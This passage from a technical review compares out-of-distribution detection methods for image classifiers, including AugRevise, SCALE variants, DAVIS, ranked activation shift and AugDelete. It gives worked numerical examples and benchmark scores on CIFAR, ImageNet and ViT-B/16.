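The claim holds up better on smaller images. On CIFAR-100, AugRevise with NNGuide averages 84.51%, three points above the best score on the plain network in the same comparison. On CIFAR-10, AugRevise with KNN scores 94.96%, level with T2FNorm, which normalises features during training and scores 94.89%. On ImageNet-200, AugRevise with NNGuide averages 90.31% over the five OOD sets, against 90.51% for a plain network with ASH-S. Guglielmo and Masana tuned ASH-S to its best setting, which favours it slightly, so the two are about equal.

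### Scores meant to work on any network

Another way to avoid the loss is to use a score that doesn't depend on how the network was trained. Several recent scores aim to work across networks, but their tests mostly vary the architecture and rarely the augmentation.

*Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) addresses a flaw in SCALE, whose ratio of total to strongest activations makes little sense when activations can be negative, as in most transformers. For activations of 3, 1, −2 and −1.5, the total is 0.5, and dividing by the strongest gives 0.17. Kim and colleagues use absolute values instead, which gives 7.5 / 3 = 2.5. They then reduce the multiplier according to the share of the evidence, by magnitude, that counts against the predicted class. If three features contribute +6, +2 and −2 to the largest logit, that share is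 2/10. This share tended to be smaller for known images on all the networks they examined.

Their ten ImageNet networks range from ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-B and DeiT3-B, so architecture and training recipe change together. Taking absolute values can't help the v2 ResNet-50, because its features are never negative and the corrected multiplier is therefore identical to SCALE's. Only the sign penalty could make a difference for that network.

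DAVIS adds statistics that networks normally discard when they average each feature over the image. Its tests used PyTorch's official models for six architectures. It still has to be adjusted to the network, with a constant of 0.5 for older convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 and 2.0 for newer networks such as Swin-B.

Guglielmo and Masana's ranked activation shift (RAS) has no such setting. It replaces an image's features with a fixed list of values, the average sorted features of known images. The strongest feature gets the largest value, the next strongest gets the second largest, and so on. Then it computes the energy score. Suppose the list is 1.4, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and a car has the features (0.1, 3.0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3) in the five-feature network from the first section. They become (0, 1.4, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2), and the car's energy score drops from 3.37 to 1.97. The dog's rises from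 2.24 to 2.34, so it now scores higher than the car. Only the order of an image's features affects the result, so a recipe that only shrinks them doesn't change the score.

Guglielmo and Masana tested RAS on heavily augmented networks, although they chose those networks for other reasons. One is a ResNet-50, probably torchvision's v2 network. Combining RAS with the relative Mahalanobis score cut its FPR95 from 62.5% to 49.8%, whereas scaling the features to a common length instead raised it to 70.4%.

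Another is torchvision's ViT-B/16, the same network that Xiong and colleagues repaired. Both groups' figures for its accuracy (81.14%) and for the plain energy score (72.35%, averaged over five OOD sets) agree exactly, so their results are comparable:

| Method on ViT-B/16 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Energy | 72.35 |
| SCALE | 68.64 |
| RAS with energy | 81.48 |
| KNN | 84.13 |
| AugDelete with energy | 87.67 |

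RAS gains nine points over the energy score but keeps the old last layer. KNN, which ignores that layer, does better, and retraining the layer with AugDelete does better still. AugDelete needs some labelled training images, while RAS needs only a few unlabelled known images, so RAS remains an option for someone who has the network but not its training set. Neither paper tests RAS on a network after AugDelete.
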